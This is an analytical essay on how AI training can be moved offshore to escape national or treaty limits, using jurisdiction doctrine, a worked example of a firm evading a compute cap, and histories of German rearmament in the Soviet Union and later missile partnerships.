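# Offshore AI Development and the Reach of National and Treaty Limits

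## How AI work moves abroad and what a state's law can reach

Offshore AI development means training or running AI models outside the country whose rules the developer would ordinarily face. A government may require a licence for very large models, restrict the data that go into them, or agree by treaty that nobody under its authority will train models above a certain size. Such rules usually cover only what happens on the territory of the state that made them. AI work can move abroad while the company that pays for it, the engineers who direct it and the customers who use the result all stay at home. This is called jurisdictional arbitrage, which means placing an activity where the law is weaker or does not apply while keeping its benefits.

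Moving AI work abroad does not always put it beyond a state's law. An engineer's nationality or a chip's origin can give a state grounds to regulate activity outside its borders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 775 data-center projects outside the United States, calls such a ground a jurisdictional hook. Several states may have hooks in the same data center: the state where it stands, the home state of the company that runs it, and the state whose users have data inside. A state that claims jurisdiction may still be unable to stop a computation or get its records. Its ability to do so depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and its agreements with other governments.

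### What has to be in one place

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). A large run needs chips, electricity, data and people, but only the chips and electricity tie it to a location.

The chips in a training run all work on the same model at once. After each small step they have to combine their results before any of them can continue, so builders put thousands of them in one building or on one campus and connect them with very fast cables. Developers can split a run between sites, but this makes it somewhat slower and takes some extra engineering. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them need up to 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. A grid connection of that size takes time to get and can't be moved to another country. This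 constrains the building's owner much more than a tenant, who can rent elsewhere.

Training data can be sent abroad quickly. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), at roughly four bytes each, fills 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in about 13 hours. Engineers can start, monitor and repair a training run by remote login from another continent. Somebody has to be on site to replace failed parts, but that person can be a data center employee who knows nothing about the model. The finished model is also a file. With a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, it takes up 2 terabytes and can be sent home over the same line in under half an hour.

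The machines are in the host state, whose officials can visit, switch off or seize them, but the developer's home state has most of what makes the machines useful.

### The routes abroad

A company can build or lease a data center in another country. This gives it the most control over the hardware but the least flexibility, because it ends up with expensive fixed assets under foreign law.

Renting computing power is quicker. The renter owns no chips and instead pays a provider for time on its machines, which it uses over a network. This is called infrastructure as a service. Richardson and colleagues point out that a handful of firms dominate the market, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent behind them. A renter may therefore involve a third country without meaning to, because the machines can be in one state while the company that operates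 them is subject to another's laws.

A company can work through a foreign subsidiary without moving anything physical. The parent company registers a new company abroad, which is a separate legal person, and the new company signs the rental contract and owns the finished model. The subsidiary may have few or no employees. Lawyers usually combine this route with one of the others.

The last route is a partnership, in which a foreign firm or government supplies the site, power or money and the developer supplies the know-how. States have used this route as well as companies. In the 1920s, the German army trained in the Soviet Union with weapons that the Treaty of Versailles denied it at home. Unlike a landlord, a partner government may want the work to succeed and can use its sovereignty to protect it.

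### Making a rule and enforcing it

Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, distinguishes prescriptive jurisdiction, the authority to make rules, from enforcement jurisdiction, the authority to make people comply with them. International lawyers also recognize adjudicative jurisdiction, the authority of courts to decide cases. A state may make it a crime for its citizens to do something in a foreign country. But its agents need that country's consent before they arrest a person, seize property or perform any other governmental act there, according to Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*.

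A state that makes rules for conduct abroad therefore has to enforce them at home, against people and assets within its reach, such as an engineer who flies back for a holiday, a bank account, or a parent company with offices in the capital. The state must also have had the authority to make the rule. The International Law Commission (2006), the UN's body of experts on international law, explained that enforcement is valid only if the rule was validly made. Without that authority, enforcement breaks international law even on the state's own territory.

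### The *Lotus* judgment

The leading authority on both kinds of jurisdiction is still the *Lotus* case, which arose from a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas in the Aegean, sinking it and killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the League of Nations era. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

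Turkey won in 1927, on the president's casting vote. The Court held that, unless some rule permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". But a state may apply its laws and courts on its own territory to things that happened abroad, and international law leaves it "a wide measure of discretion" to do so, subject only to specific prohibitions. The Court also reasoned that the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory for this purpose, so Turkey could reach the effects of the offence even though the accused had been on a French ship. Turkey arrested him after his ship came into a Turkish port, without sending anyone to France.

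The judgment's ban on enforcement abroad still stands, and Kamminga calls it uncontroversial. Treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982 reversed its specific result for collisions, as Serdy (2026) recounts in a centenary defence of the judgment, so that only the accused's flag state or state of nationality may now prosecute. In 2020, however, a tribunal revived part of the judgment's reasoning in the case of the *Enrica Lexie*, an Italian merchant ship from which an Italian military detachment had shot dead two Indian fishermen. The tribunal found that the shooting was not an incident of navigation, so the treaty rule did not apply, and that India had jurisdiction alongside Italy.

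The main disagreement is over the passage in the 1927 judgment that leaves states a "wide measure of discretion". Three judges of the International Court of Justice (2002), Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal, called it the "high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations" and thought other tendencies had significantly overtaken it. (They wrote in a separate opinion; Serdy credits the remark to the Court itself, which did not rule on the point.) Kamminga finds that states do not act as if they may do anything that no rule forbids, and concludes that a state needs a sufficient connection with the conduct it regulates. Oxman thinks it unclear which theory is right but would require a connection under either. Even Serdy, who believes the 1927 case was decided correctly, regards it as absurd to read it as giving every state jurisdiction over everything. These writers would mostly agree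 that a state that wants to regulate a training run abroad should be able to show a connection to the run, and that it cannot rely on the 1927 passage if it has none.

### What counts as a connection

States most often base jurisdiction on territory. A state has jurisdiction over all persons, property and activities on its soil, including foreign-owned servers. It may also claim jurisdiction over an offence that happens only partly there. In Oxman's example, someone in one country defrauds victims in another, and both countries may claim territorial jurisdiction.

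Nationality is as old a basis for jurisdiction as territory, and nearly as secure. A state may regulate its own nationals wherever they act, and Kamminga includes companies, ships and aircraft that have its nationality. A company's nationality is harder to determine than a person's, because some states go by where the company is registered, others by where it has its seat, and some, for certain purposes, by who owns it.

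Under the effects doctrine, a state claims authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. American courts developed the doctrine in competition cases, and the European Union, after years of European complaint, adopted something similar. The International Law Commission distinguishes it from the narrower principle of objective territoriality, which requires some element of the conduct itself to occur in the state; Oxman treats the two as a single principle. The distinction could matter a good deal for AI. If people in one country use a model that a foreign company trained entirely in another, no part of the training occurred where the model is used, so a state that wants to punish the training will need the effects doctrine, which is the more contested of the two. The effects in the *Lotus* case were a sunken ship and eight deaths, whereas economic effects spread to many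 countries at once and would let all of them regulate the same act.

The protective principle covers foreign threats to a state's essential interests, such as counterfeit currency, forged passports or a planned coup. Nobody disputes that the principle exists, but Kamminga calls it an uncertain basis for jurisdiction because its conditions are ill-defined. A government might argue that a sufficiently dangerous model threatens its security, but this would stretch the principle well past its settled uses.

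Universality allows any state to prosecute a few crimes, among them piracy, genocide, war crimes and torture, whoever committed them and wherever. Training a model without a licence is not one of them. States could, however, borrow a device from the treaties on hijacking and torture, which oblige each party to prosecute or extradite a suspect found on its territory. The three judges of the International Court of Justice thought people called this "universal jurisdiction" too loosely, since it depends on the suspect's presence. (A further basis, the nationality of the victim, has won acceptance mainly for terrorism and similar crimes and has little to offer here.)

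These connections overlap, and a rule that fits one of them is not automatically lawful. Kamminga observes that states pick whichever principle suits their existing policy: the United States favors the effects doctrine, which supports its commercial policy, and distrusts universality, which could put its soldiers before foreign courts. One state's valid claim does not cancel another's. A run may be legal where the machines are located but illegal under the law of the developer's home state, and no general rule determines which law prevails.

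### Treaties bind the states that join them

A treaty adds obligations between governments, but under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, it creates no obligations or rights for a third state without that state's consent. For obligations, Article 35 also requires that the parties intend to bind the third state and that it expressly accept in writing. A non-party state that hosts AI work banned by a treaty therefore does not breach that treaty. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can bind non-parties if it becomes customary international law, but no limit on AI training has that status.

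A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join.

Treaties usually bind companies only indirectly. A treaty binds a government, which then passes a law that binds the company, and that law may not match the treaty. A treaty might oblige each party to stop its companies from training large models anywhere, while a party's own statute mentions only data centers on its soil. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the government could not use its own law as an excuse for failing to perform the treaty, but a company that trained a large model abroad would have complied with the only law that applied to it.

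### Breach, avoidance and "avoision"

A company breaks the law if it trains a model in defiance of a rule that covers it, but not if it simply picks a cheaper site abroad and does nothing the rule was meant to prevent. A good deal of offshore work falls between these two cases. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call this "avoision". Conduct meets their test if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and makes economic sense for the firm.

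They apply the idea to the European Union's AI Act and sort the conduct into three tiers by what the firm is trying to escape. In the top tier, the firm puts itself outside the law's *scope*. Seed producers did this when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops: they altered plants with radiation and chemicals, which the rules did not count as genetic modification. In the middle tier, the firm stays within the law's scope but claims an *exemption*, as Japan did when it killed about 330 whales a year under a clause for scientific research. In the bottom tier, the firm accepts regulation but arranges to fall into a more lightly regulated *category*, as Chrysler did with a 2001 car that it designed to count as a light truck.

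Relocation belongs mostly to the top tier. Yew and colleagues give the example of a developer that moves training out of the EU because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers machine learning done elsewhere. They also describe a case in which the tactic failed, at least at the first stage. Google argued, against a claim under Illinois's biometric privacy law, that the relevant conduct had happened on remote servers outside the state. The court refused to dismiss the claim because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address, which was enough of a connection to the state for the case to proceed.

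The taxonomy is a set of predictions based mostly on evidence from other industries, because firms had had little time to respond to the AI Act when Yew and colleagues wrote. The second part of the test is also hard to apply, because the AI Act aims both to promote innovation and to protect people from harm. A firm can often say that it serves one purpose while a critic says that it defeats the other. A treaty or statute that limits the size of training runs has a plainer purpose, so it is easier to recognise that moving an oversized run across a border defeats it.

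### A worked example: Firm F

Suppose State A has joined an agreement that bars unlicensed training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Firm F has its headquarters in A and wants to train a model above the limit without a licence. It forms a subsidiary in State B, which has not joined, and rents chips in State C from an operator whose headquarters are in State D. C and D may or may not have joined.

| Part of the project | Connection |
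|---|---|
| Firm F's headquarters | State A |
| F's engineers | nationals of State A |
| Users of the finished model | State A |
| Subsidiary | State B |
| Chips, building and power | State C |
| Data center operator's headquarters | State D |
| Design of the chips | United States |

The number of chips follows from the size of the run. At its peak an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training, but in a large run it spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips. A fair figure for useful work is 4 × 10^14 per second. Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip contributes

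4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.11 × 10^21 FLOP.

Reaching 10^26 FLOP in ninety days therefore takes about 32,150 chips. F rents 32,500, which takes the run to about 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the limit. With 32,000 chips, it would have stayed just under. Over 180 days, F could do the same work with half as many chips. The 32,500 chips alone would draw up to about 23 megawatts. The electricity supplier in C could hardly miss a load that large, but it cannot tell from the meter what the chips are computing.

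Whether F has broken the law depends heavily on how A drafted its statute. If the statute bars only unlicensed runs on A's territory, F has complied with its wording but defeated its purpose, which is avoision of the top tier. If the statute also covers runs that companies from A commission or control abroad, the same conduct puts F in breach, even if B and C allow it. If the agreement required A to cover such runs and A's parliament left them out, A has breached its obligation to the other parties, but F has not broken the law.

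## Limits tied to territory: the German army in the Soviet Union, 1922–1933

The Treaty of Versailles of June 1919 cut the German army to 100,000 men and denied it military aircraft, tanks and poison gas. The army, known as the Reichswehr, later worked with all three in the Soviet Union. It ran an air base at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, a tank school called Kama near Kazan, and a gas testing ground called Tomka near the lower Volga. It also helped German firms set up arms factories there. Some articles of the treaty covered only what happened in Germany, while others bound the German state, its army or its nationals without mentioning a place. The army's programme in the Soviet Union faced both kinds of limit.

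### What the treaty forbade, and where

Article 171 is the clearest example of a limit tied to place. In the text that the Nuremberg Trials Project reproduces as *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), the manufacture and importation of poison gas "are strictly forbidden in Germany". A later sentence prohibits "the manufacture and the importation into Germany" of tanks and armoured cars. The words "into Germany" strictly apply only to importation, but the article as a whole concerns what Germany may have on its soil, and it is hard to read it as a ban on driving tanks at Kazan. Article 176, which limits the number of military schools, also applies to schools "in Germany". Article 170 deals with the border, and prohibits importing war material, exporting it, and manufacturing it for foreign countries.

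Other articles did not mention place. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) summarises the air clauses as barring Germany from having any military or naval air forces. Article 198 set this ban as a limit on what the German armed forces could include, and a squadron is part of an army wherever it is stationed. Article 160 dissolved the General Staff, confined the army to keeping order and controlling the frontiers, and banned other organizations "for preparation for war". Article 175 barred officers the army had not kept on from taking part in any military exercise.

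Article 179 was the only article that dealt directly with work abroad. Germany agreed not to send a military, naval or air mission to any foreign country. It also agreed to take measures to stop its nationals from leaving to join a foreign force, to help train one, or to give military instruction abroad. The article covers Germans who enlist or teach but does not mention Germans who go abroad to learn from other Germans, so it is narrower than the ban on going abroad for military training that Tanner describes. The Allies promised in return not to employ German instructors, but Soviet Russia was not a party to the treaty and had made no such promise.

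| Activity | Article | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing gas and tanks on Soviet soil | 171 | Gap: the ban covered manufacture and import in Germany |
| Building tank prototypes in Germany, then testing them at Kama | 171 | Breach, because of the building |
| Running a tank school near Kazan | 176 | Gap: the limit covered schools in Germany |
| Running an air unit at Lipetsk | 198 | Breach, if the unit belonged to the German armed forces |
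| Refresher courses for former wartime pilots | 175 | Breach, for officers the army had not kept on |
| Teaching Soviet airmen; a permanent military office in Moscow | 179 | Breach |
| Bringing shells home; sending bombs and warplanes out | 170 | Breach |
| A German firm building aircraft near Moscow | 170 | Unclear |

The result for Lipetsk depends on whether the men there were soldiers, and officially they were not. The fullest first-hand account is Helm Speidel's *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953). Speidel, one of the few officers who knew of the programme, planned parts of it in Berlin and flew in Russia. He wrote from memory because the army had destroyed most of the papers. He recalls that officers going to Russia for a long stay first left the army, which removed them from its official list. The army promised to take them back, but they had no legal right to return. An inspectorate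 in the defence ministry still paid them and gave them their orders, so in practice the unit was a German air force.

The factories are harder to judge because the treaty bound the German state, and aircraft companies were not parties to it. Germany passed a law on the import and export of war material in December 1920, according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*, the official US edition. But a company that built aircraft near Moscow for the Soviet air force did not carry them across a German border. The treaty's clause against making arms for foreign countries might have covered such a company, but only if the clause applied to German firms abroad.

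Even the gaps in the table are open to dispute. The ban in Article 160 on organizations "for preparation for war" had no territorial limit, so an Allied lawyer could have argued that it covered a tank school run from Berlin, even if the school was abroad. The Reichswehr does not seem to have relied on the gaps either. Its gas chemists travelled as employees of an invented agricultural company, even though Article 171 arguably allowed their tests.

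### From first contacts to the Junkers scandal

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the Reichswehr from 1920 to 1926, wanted an ally against Poland, which had received former German territory and was close to France. The Bolsheviks were at war with Poland in 1920. In *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* (2024), the historian Ian Ona Johnson traces two early channels between the Germans and the Bolsheviks. One was a prisoner-of-war exchange, which gave each side an office in the other's capital. The other was Karl Radek, a senior Bolshevik whom the Germans had arrested in January 1919 and then kept in some comfort. Through these contacts, Seeckt sent Enver Pasha, a former Turkish minister in hiding, to Moscow as an unofficial envoy. Enver crash-landed in Lithuania on his first attempt, but in August 1920 he reached Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army.

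Serious negotiations began in 1921, when the Reichswehr set up a secret office for Russian affairs. On 16 April 1922 the two governments signed the Treaty of Rapallo, which restored diplomatic relations and cancelled their claims on each other. The editor who introduced Speidel's memoir concluded that the treaty did not have the secret military annex people had long suspected, and that the military arrangements developed alongside it through separate talks.

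At first Seeckt wanted factories more than bases. German firms would make banned weapons in Russia, keep their specialists employed and supply Germany in a future war. The Soviet government would get investment and modern industry. From March 1922 the Reichswehr invested in an aircraft plant that the Junkers company ran at Fili, outside Moscow, and a chemical weapons complex near Samara called Bersol.

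The money came from a part of the defence budget that officials called the "blue" budget. Speidel says that ministers and a few trusted members of parliament's budget committee saw the real figures, while parliament as a whole voted on a version with invented items. The secret air programme alone received about 10 million marks a year. Marshal Foch of France had proposed controls on German military spending in January 1919. Tanner recounts that the treaty left them out and that Germany took advantage by investing heavily in military research.

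Johnson disagrees with Speidel's editor about how much the civilian government knew. In *Sowing the Wind*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Johnson says the funds were hidden from the government and its ministers were largely unaware. Speidel's editor, citing testimony from several generals, says the decade's chancellors, defence ministers and foreign ministers all knew. Speidel says he briefed one defence minister himself. The dispute affects who was politically to blame, but not Germany's responsibility under the treaty, because a state is responsible for its army's actions.

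Most of the industrial ventures failed, largely because Russia was so poor and chaotic after its civil war. The Junkers plant became one of the more productive aircraft factories in the Soviet Union, but it lost a great deal of money and disappointed both sides. Its owner eventually passed details of the arrangement to members of the German parliament. On 3 December 1926 (2 December according to Speidel's editor), the *Manchester Guardian* reported shipments of munitions from Russia to the Reichswehr. Two weeks later the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann told parliament about the secret office, the Junkers contract and three munitions ships from Leningrad, and the government fell.

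The scandal did little damage to the programme. In parliament it turned into a quarrel between Social Democrats, who accused Moscow of supplying shells for use against German workers, and Communists, who dismissed the story as a fairy tale. Cooperation paused briefly and then expanded, with the approval of Stalin and the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann. The emphasis moved from factories to training and testing bases, which did not have to make a profit and had no owner to complain about losses.

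### Lipetsk, Kama and Tomka

German workers began enlarging the airfield at Lipetsk in 1924, and the Reichswehr leased it in 1925. From outside it looked like the base of a Soviet squadron, and Soviet militia guarded the perimeter. The first German pupils were wartime fighter pilots on refresher courses. Serving officers followed in 1926, and from 1928 the army sent young men straight from school, before they formally enlisted. Civilian flying schools in Germany could teach pupils to fly but not to fight in the air, which required warplanes.

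Historians give different numbers for Lipetsk because they count different people. Speidel counts about 120 fighter pilots trained there between 1925 and 1933, and about 100 observers (the officers who navigated, took photographs and directed artillery fire) between 1928 and 1930. About 200 Germans were there in a typical summer, and about 300 after 1930, when testing became the main work. Johnson's figure of nearly 1,000 covers all the Germans who lived at the base during its existence, including mechanics and engineers. Speidel's total of about 450 trained airmen available when Germany began to rearm openly includes men who had trained in Germany.

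The Reichswehr also tested the military equipment on its new aircraft at Lipetsk. Engineers could fly a prototype in Germany as long as it carried no weapons, and they could test cameras there because civilian firms used them too. They had to test bombs, guns and bomb sights in Russia. By the end of the 1931 season the army had settled on six types of aircraft that were ready for mass production: two fighters, two long-range reconnaissance aircraft and two short-range ones.

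The sources differ on when the Kama tank school opened and how many students it trained. The two armies agreed on the school in December 1926. Johnson dates its opening to 1927 and Speidel, writing from memory, to about 1930, but regular courses seem to have started in 1929. Johnson counts more than 200 Soviet and German students over several summers. The usual figure for German graduates is about thirty, so if both numbers are right, most of the students were Soviet. Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall sent engineers and prototypes, and Johnson traces the main German tanks of the Second World War back to this work.

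The gas programme began with a contract in August 1926 and a first site at Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow. Chemists there tested methods of spraying gas from aircraft, including some meant for attacks on cities. The spraying was too inaccurate to continue so close to the capital, so the work moved to Tomka, in the Saratov region. The programme's military value to Germany was doubtful, because the experiments convinced Reichswehr leaders that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning.

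The Soviet side gained a great deal. Soviet mechanics trained at Lipetsk, Soviet pilots flew the German prototypes, and 156 senior officers went to Germany for courses and manoeuvres. The head of mechanization in the Red Army reported that Kama had contributed a Krupp suspension, welded hulls and gun sights to Soviet tanks. Speidel complains that the exchange was one-sided, and that the Soviets kept promising to show their newest aircraft, then finding reasons not to. Johnson thinks the Germans gained more than Speidel suggests, and credits Soviet examples for the German dive bomber and the three-man turret on German tanks.

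The army wanted to keep the bases in 1933. Observer training had moved back to Germany after 1930, but Speidel recalls that the army still could not train and test openly at home on a large scale, so the bases seemed more urgent than ever. But in the summer of 1933 Hitler ordered the army to end its ties with the Soviet Union. Johnson attributes this partly to Hitler's hostility to the Soviet Union and partly to his view that Germany no longer had to hide its rearmament. The German ambassador in Moscow later wrote that the Soviets had taken the initiative. Speidel, whom Berlin sent to close the air base, remembered it as Hitler's order, and his editor finds this version more convincing. Korrell (2007), in *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk*, dates the withdrawal from Lipetsk to 12 October.

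Speidel's account of the closure shows how much power a host has over foreign equipment on its soil. Germany had a legal claim to everything it had imported, bought or built at Lipetsk, but it could recover only what it could move, and it needed Soviet trains and permission to move it. After local talks stalled over the newest test aircraft, a Soviet air force general in Moscow agreed to release them. The Soviets kept the hangars, the workshops, a modern hospital and about fifty worn-out fighters.

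### Why the Allies did not stop it

The Allies had created an Inter-Allied Commission of Control for each branch of the armed forces. Article 205, as quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, let inspectors go as often as they liked "to any point whatever in German territory". Tanner counts 33,381 inspections by about 400 officers and a thousand other staff. After a long interruption caused by the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, the inspectors made a general inspection of more than 2,000 visits and found that Germany had complied in 95 percent of cases. Article 205 gave them no right to visit Lipetsk, and the Soviet Union, as a non-party to the treaty, did not have to let them in.

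The air inspectors also left early. Their commission ended in March 1922, and the smaller committee that replaced it stopped work in August 1926. That summer was the first in which serving German officers trained as fighter pilots at Lipetsk. On 12 December 1926, nine days after the *Manchester Guardian* article, the Allies and Germany agreed that the military commission would leave too. It withdrew on 31 January 1927.

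Ignorance does not explain the timing. *The Origins of World War II* (2022), a Foreign Policy Research Institute review of Johnson's book on the partnership, says the outlines of the collaboration leaked to the European press while it was going on. In *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, Johnson told the Nanovic Institute that one thing that surprised him in his research was how much people had known at the time.

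The Allies disagreed about what to do with Germany. France had dominated the military commission until 1923, when a change in the voting rules gave the British members a veto and slowed its work considerably. By 1927, in Johnson's account, Britain saw Germany as a possible partner and France saw it as a future enemy. The Locarno agreements of 1925, which guaranteed Germany's western borders, had given the Allies another form of security, and a British member of the commission believed that the Allies withdrew the commission in return for the agreements. Belgium's foreign minister said much the same in a February 1927 speech, preserved in Papers Past as *Germany Broken*. He admitted that a few more months of inspection might have been useful, but he thought Locarno was more valuable and doubted anyone could permanently stop a disarmed nation of millions from rearming.

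The public and secret verdicts on German disarmament were very different. Time's 1927 article *International* reported Foch's announcement that Germany had met its obligations in full, and added that he knew this was untrue. The commission's final report went to the League of Nations in July 1927 and stayed in the League's archives. In November 1933 Anthony Eden was still telling the House of Commons that publication was a matter for the League (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 November 1933 vol 281 c548*). That month a Belgian senator had parts of the report published. The press summary in Papers Past's *Germany's Obligations* lists hidden arms, new fortifications, a militarized police force and an army training for war. Johnson quotes a harsher sentence, that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming", but gives no reference for it. The findings in the press summary all concern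 Germany itself, where the inspectors had been able to look.

Article 213 of the treaty offered one way to investigate work abroad. It required Germany to assist any investigation that the League's Council ordered by majority vote, and it did not limit such investigations to German territory. After 1927 the League's experts had no right to inspect sites in Germany, and the Soviet Union would not have let them into Lipetsk. But the Council could at least have demanded the budget papers and travel records in Berlin. According to Johnson, there was effectively no international response to the revelations.

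### How much did German rearmament depend on the bases?

Johnson makes the strongest claim for the importance of the Soviet bases, arguing in his War on the Rocks essay that Hitler could not have launched his wars of conquest without the technical results of the cooperation. The bases gave Germany tested prototypes, trained instructors and new tactics, which allowed its army to expand quickly after 1933. The army tripled in size within two years, and by 1936 French generals believed it was the strongest in Europe.

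Speidel supports part of this. He considered the practical experience at Lipetsk a precondition for the new air force, and the roughly 220 pilots and observers who trained there equal about half of his total for 1933. But he had helped to run the programme and had reason to favour it, and many of his details point to a smaller role. The training aircraft were outdated and wearing out. They climbed poorly and had no oxygen equipment, so pilots got little practice at high altitude. The instructors used First World War manuals until they had written new ones. The secret air programme spent 10 million marks a year, of which only 2 million went to running Lipetsk and about 5 million to flying schools, exercises and squadrons inside Germany.

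Tanner attributes the secret rearmament to Germany's failure to dissolve its General Staff, which kept planning under Seeckt in defiance of Article 160. On this view, the Soviet Union gave Germany somewhere to carry out a policy it would have pursued anyway. Speidel's editor also rejects the idea that the work of the 1920s led directly to the end of the treaty or to the German-Soviet pact of 1939. Johnson, by contrast, calls the pact the culmination of a two-decade effort.

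The evidence supports a claim somewhat weaker than Johnson's. Germany probably could not have had six combat aircraft types ready for production in 1933 without somewhere to fire their guns and drop bombs, so Lipetsk saved it years in developing them. The case is weaker for tanks, if only about thirty Germans graduated from Kama, and weakest for gas, which the army decided it did not want. Without the Soviet bases, Hitler might have been unable to go to war or might only have had to wait, depending on what the other powers did with the extra time. In 1933 France was reducing its army and Britain was cutting an already small defence budget.

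### What carries over to AI

A treaty that bars large training runs "on the territory of" each party has the same form as Article 171. A treaty that bars each party and its companies from carrying out or commissioning such runs anywhere is closer to Articles 179 and 198. Governments have good reasons to prefer the territorial form, because inspectors can visit a place and other states have little cause to object when a state regulates only its own territory. But the activity remains lawful everywhere else, so a territorial limit works only if the activity is hard to move or its results are hard to bring home.

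The Reichswehr found it hard to move its work to the Soviet Union. About two years passed between the first building work at Lipetsk and the first courses for serving officers, and everything except stone and timber had to come from Germany. Bringing the results home was easier, because the most valuable ones were trained men, test data and designs, which a ban on importing arms could not stop. An AI company that rents its chips has far less to send abroad or bring home.

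If State A's statute is purely territorial, it does not apply to Firm F's run in State C, just as Article 171 did not apply to the gas tests at Tomka. Only State C can regulate the run on territorial grounds, and only if it has a relevant law and chooses to enforce it.

The comparison fails in an important respect, because Germany was both the state bound by the treaty and the state evading it, so no authority at home was trying to stop the programme. Firm F's home government may well want to enforce its law, and can fine the company or question its engineers. The Soviet government also helped the Reichswehr. It supplied guards, waved German travellers through its border controls and shared in the results. A data center operator that rents out chips wants the rent, and may drop a customer who causes it trouble with a foreign government. A closer parallel to Lipetsk would be a state that moved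 its own AI programme to a partner country, as other states later did with weapons. If a government found a company's offshore work useful and protected it, the company's position would be much more like that of the Reichswehr.

The Soviet programme was exposed by a businessman who had lost money on it, not by the Allied inspectors. A rented training run might be discovered in a similar way, because it also depends on outsiders, such as the operator, its staff and the subsidiary's accountants, any of whom may have a reason to talk. The 1926 leak brought down a government, but the bases stayed open for almost seven more years because no Allied power was prepared to act on what it had learned.

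## Partner states that host weapons work barred elsewhere

In a third-country partnership, one side brings money or know-how that it cannot use freely at home, and the other supplies territory, cover or labour. Germany's bases in the Soviet Union in the 1920s fit this description closely, because the Treaty of Versailles bound Germany but not the Soviet Union. Three later partnerships fit less well, mainly because the rules applied to different parties. The limits on the Condor II missile applied to the European suppliers' governments, the arms embargo on South Africa applied to every state that might have armed it, and the nuclear rules applied to Syria, the host.

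### Condor II: Argentina, Egypt and Iraq

Condor II was a two-stage ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq tried to develop together from about 1984. NTI's *Iraq Missile Overview* gives its intended range as 1,000 km, while the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, gives 750 km.

No treaty prevented any of the three from owning such a missile. The main limit came in April 1987, when seven industrial countries, including the United States, West Germany and Italy, set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its members agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kg at least 300 km and of the technology to build them. The MTCR is a political understanding, so it affected companies only through each member's own export laws.

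The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, attributes Argentina's interest in the Condor II missile to regional security, prestige, a technological rivalry with Brazil and the offer of Iraqi money. Iraq was at war with Iran and wanted longer-range missiles. None of the partners could build Condor II alone, and the German firm Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm supplied most of the expertise. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt's Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*, Egypt reportedly had a fuel and test area at Abu Zaabal and a factory at Helwan. Oscar Camilión, Argentina's defence minister, said in a 1993 Los Angeles Times report that the missile plants in Argentina and Iraq seemed identical. He also confirmed that Egyptian technicians had worked in Argentina.

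After 1985 the suppliers hid their role behind a consortium called Consen, which worked through foreign subsidiaries. Its headquarters were in Munich according to the Wisconsin Project, but in Zug, Switzerland, according to NTI.

The United States knew about the project by 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *3rd World Missiles Linked to German, Italian Firms* describes a six-month sanction that Washington quietly imposed on the Italian firm SNIA. Washington lifted the sanction in April 1988, apparently because the Reagan administration wanted SNIA as a partner in its space-defence programme. US officials thought the sanction had failed. They had also appealed repeatedly to Bonn and Rome, but saw signs that German and Italian help was continuing. An arrest in California in 1988 then drew public attention to the supply network.

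According to *Missile Programs*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq withdrew from the missile project because its own missile work was going well and the war had exhausted its resources. Iraq remained interested in the technology, however. FAS's *Badr-2000*, named after the Iraqi and Egyptian version of the missile, states that Iraq ended its contracts in late 1988 and then dealt with the suppliers directly.

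Argentina continued the project for a while without its main funder. The air force had kept control of it after the country returned to civilian rule, and President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989, needed nearly two years to take it from them. His defence minister announced the cancellation in May 1991, and a new civilian space agency took over what was left. NTI dates the end of the programme to 1993, when the United States was transferring computer and nuclear technology to Argentina in exchange for ending it.

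### Israel and South Africa

In November 1977 the UN Security Council, in Resolution 418, ordered all states to stop supplying South Africa with arms and with licences to make them. The order bound every UN member, including Israel, wherever the transfer took place. For existing contracts, the Council only called on governments to review them with a view to ending them. The resolution did not forbid South Africa to build missiles itself.

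Fifteen months later, a South African general visited Israel "in connection with a long range surface-to-surface missile", according to the archive summary of the South African Defence Force's *Report on Special Visit to Israel* (1979). NTI's *South Africa Missile Overview* says the two countries later developed a ballistic missile under cover of a civilian space programme. South Africa's state arms company, Armscor, built a test range at Overberg, on the country's southern tip.

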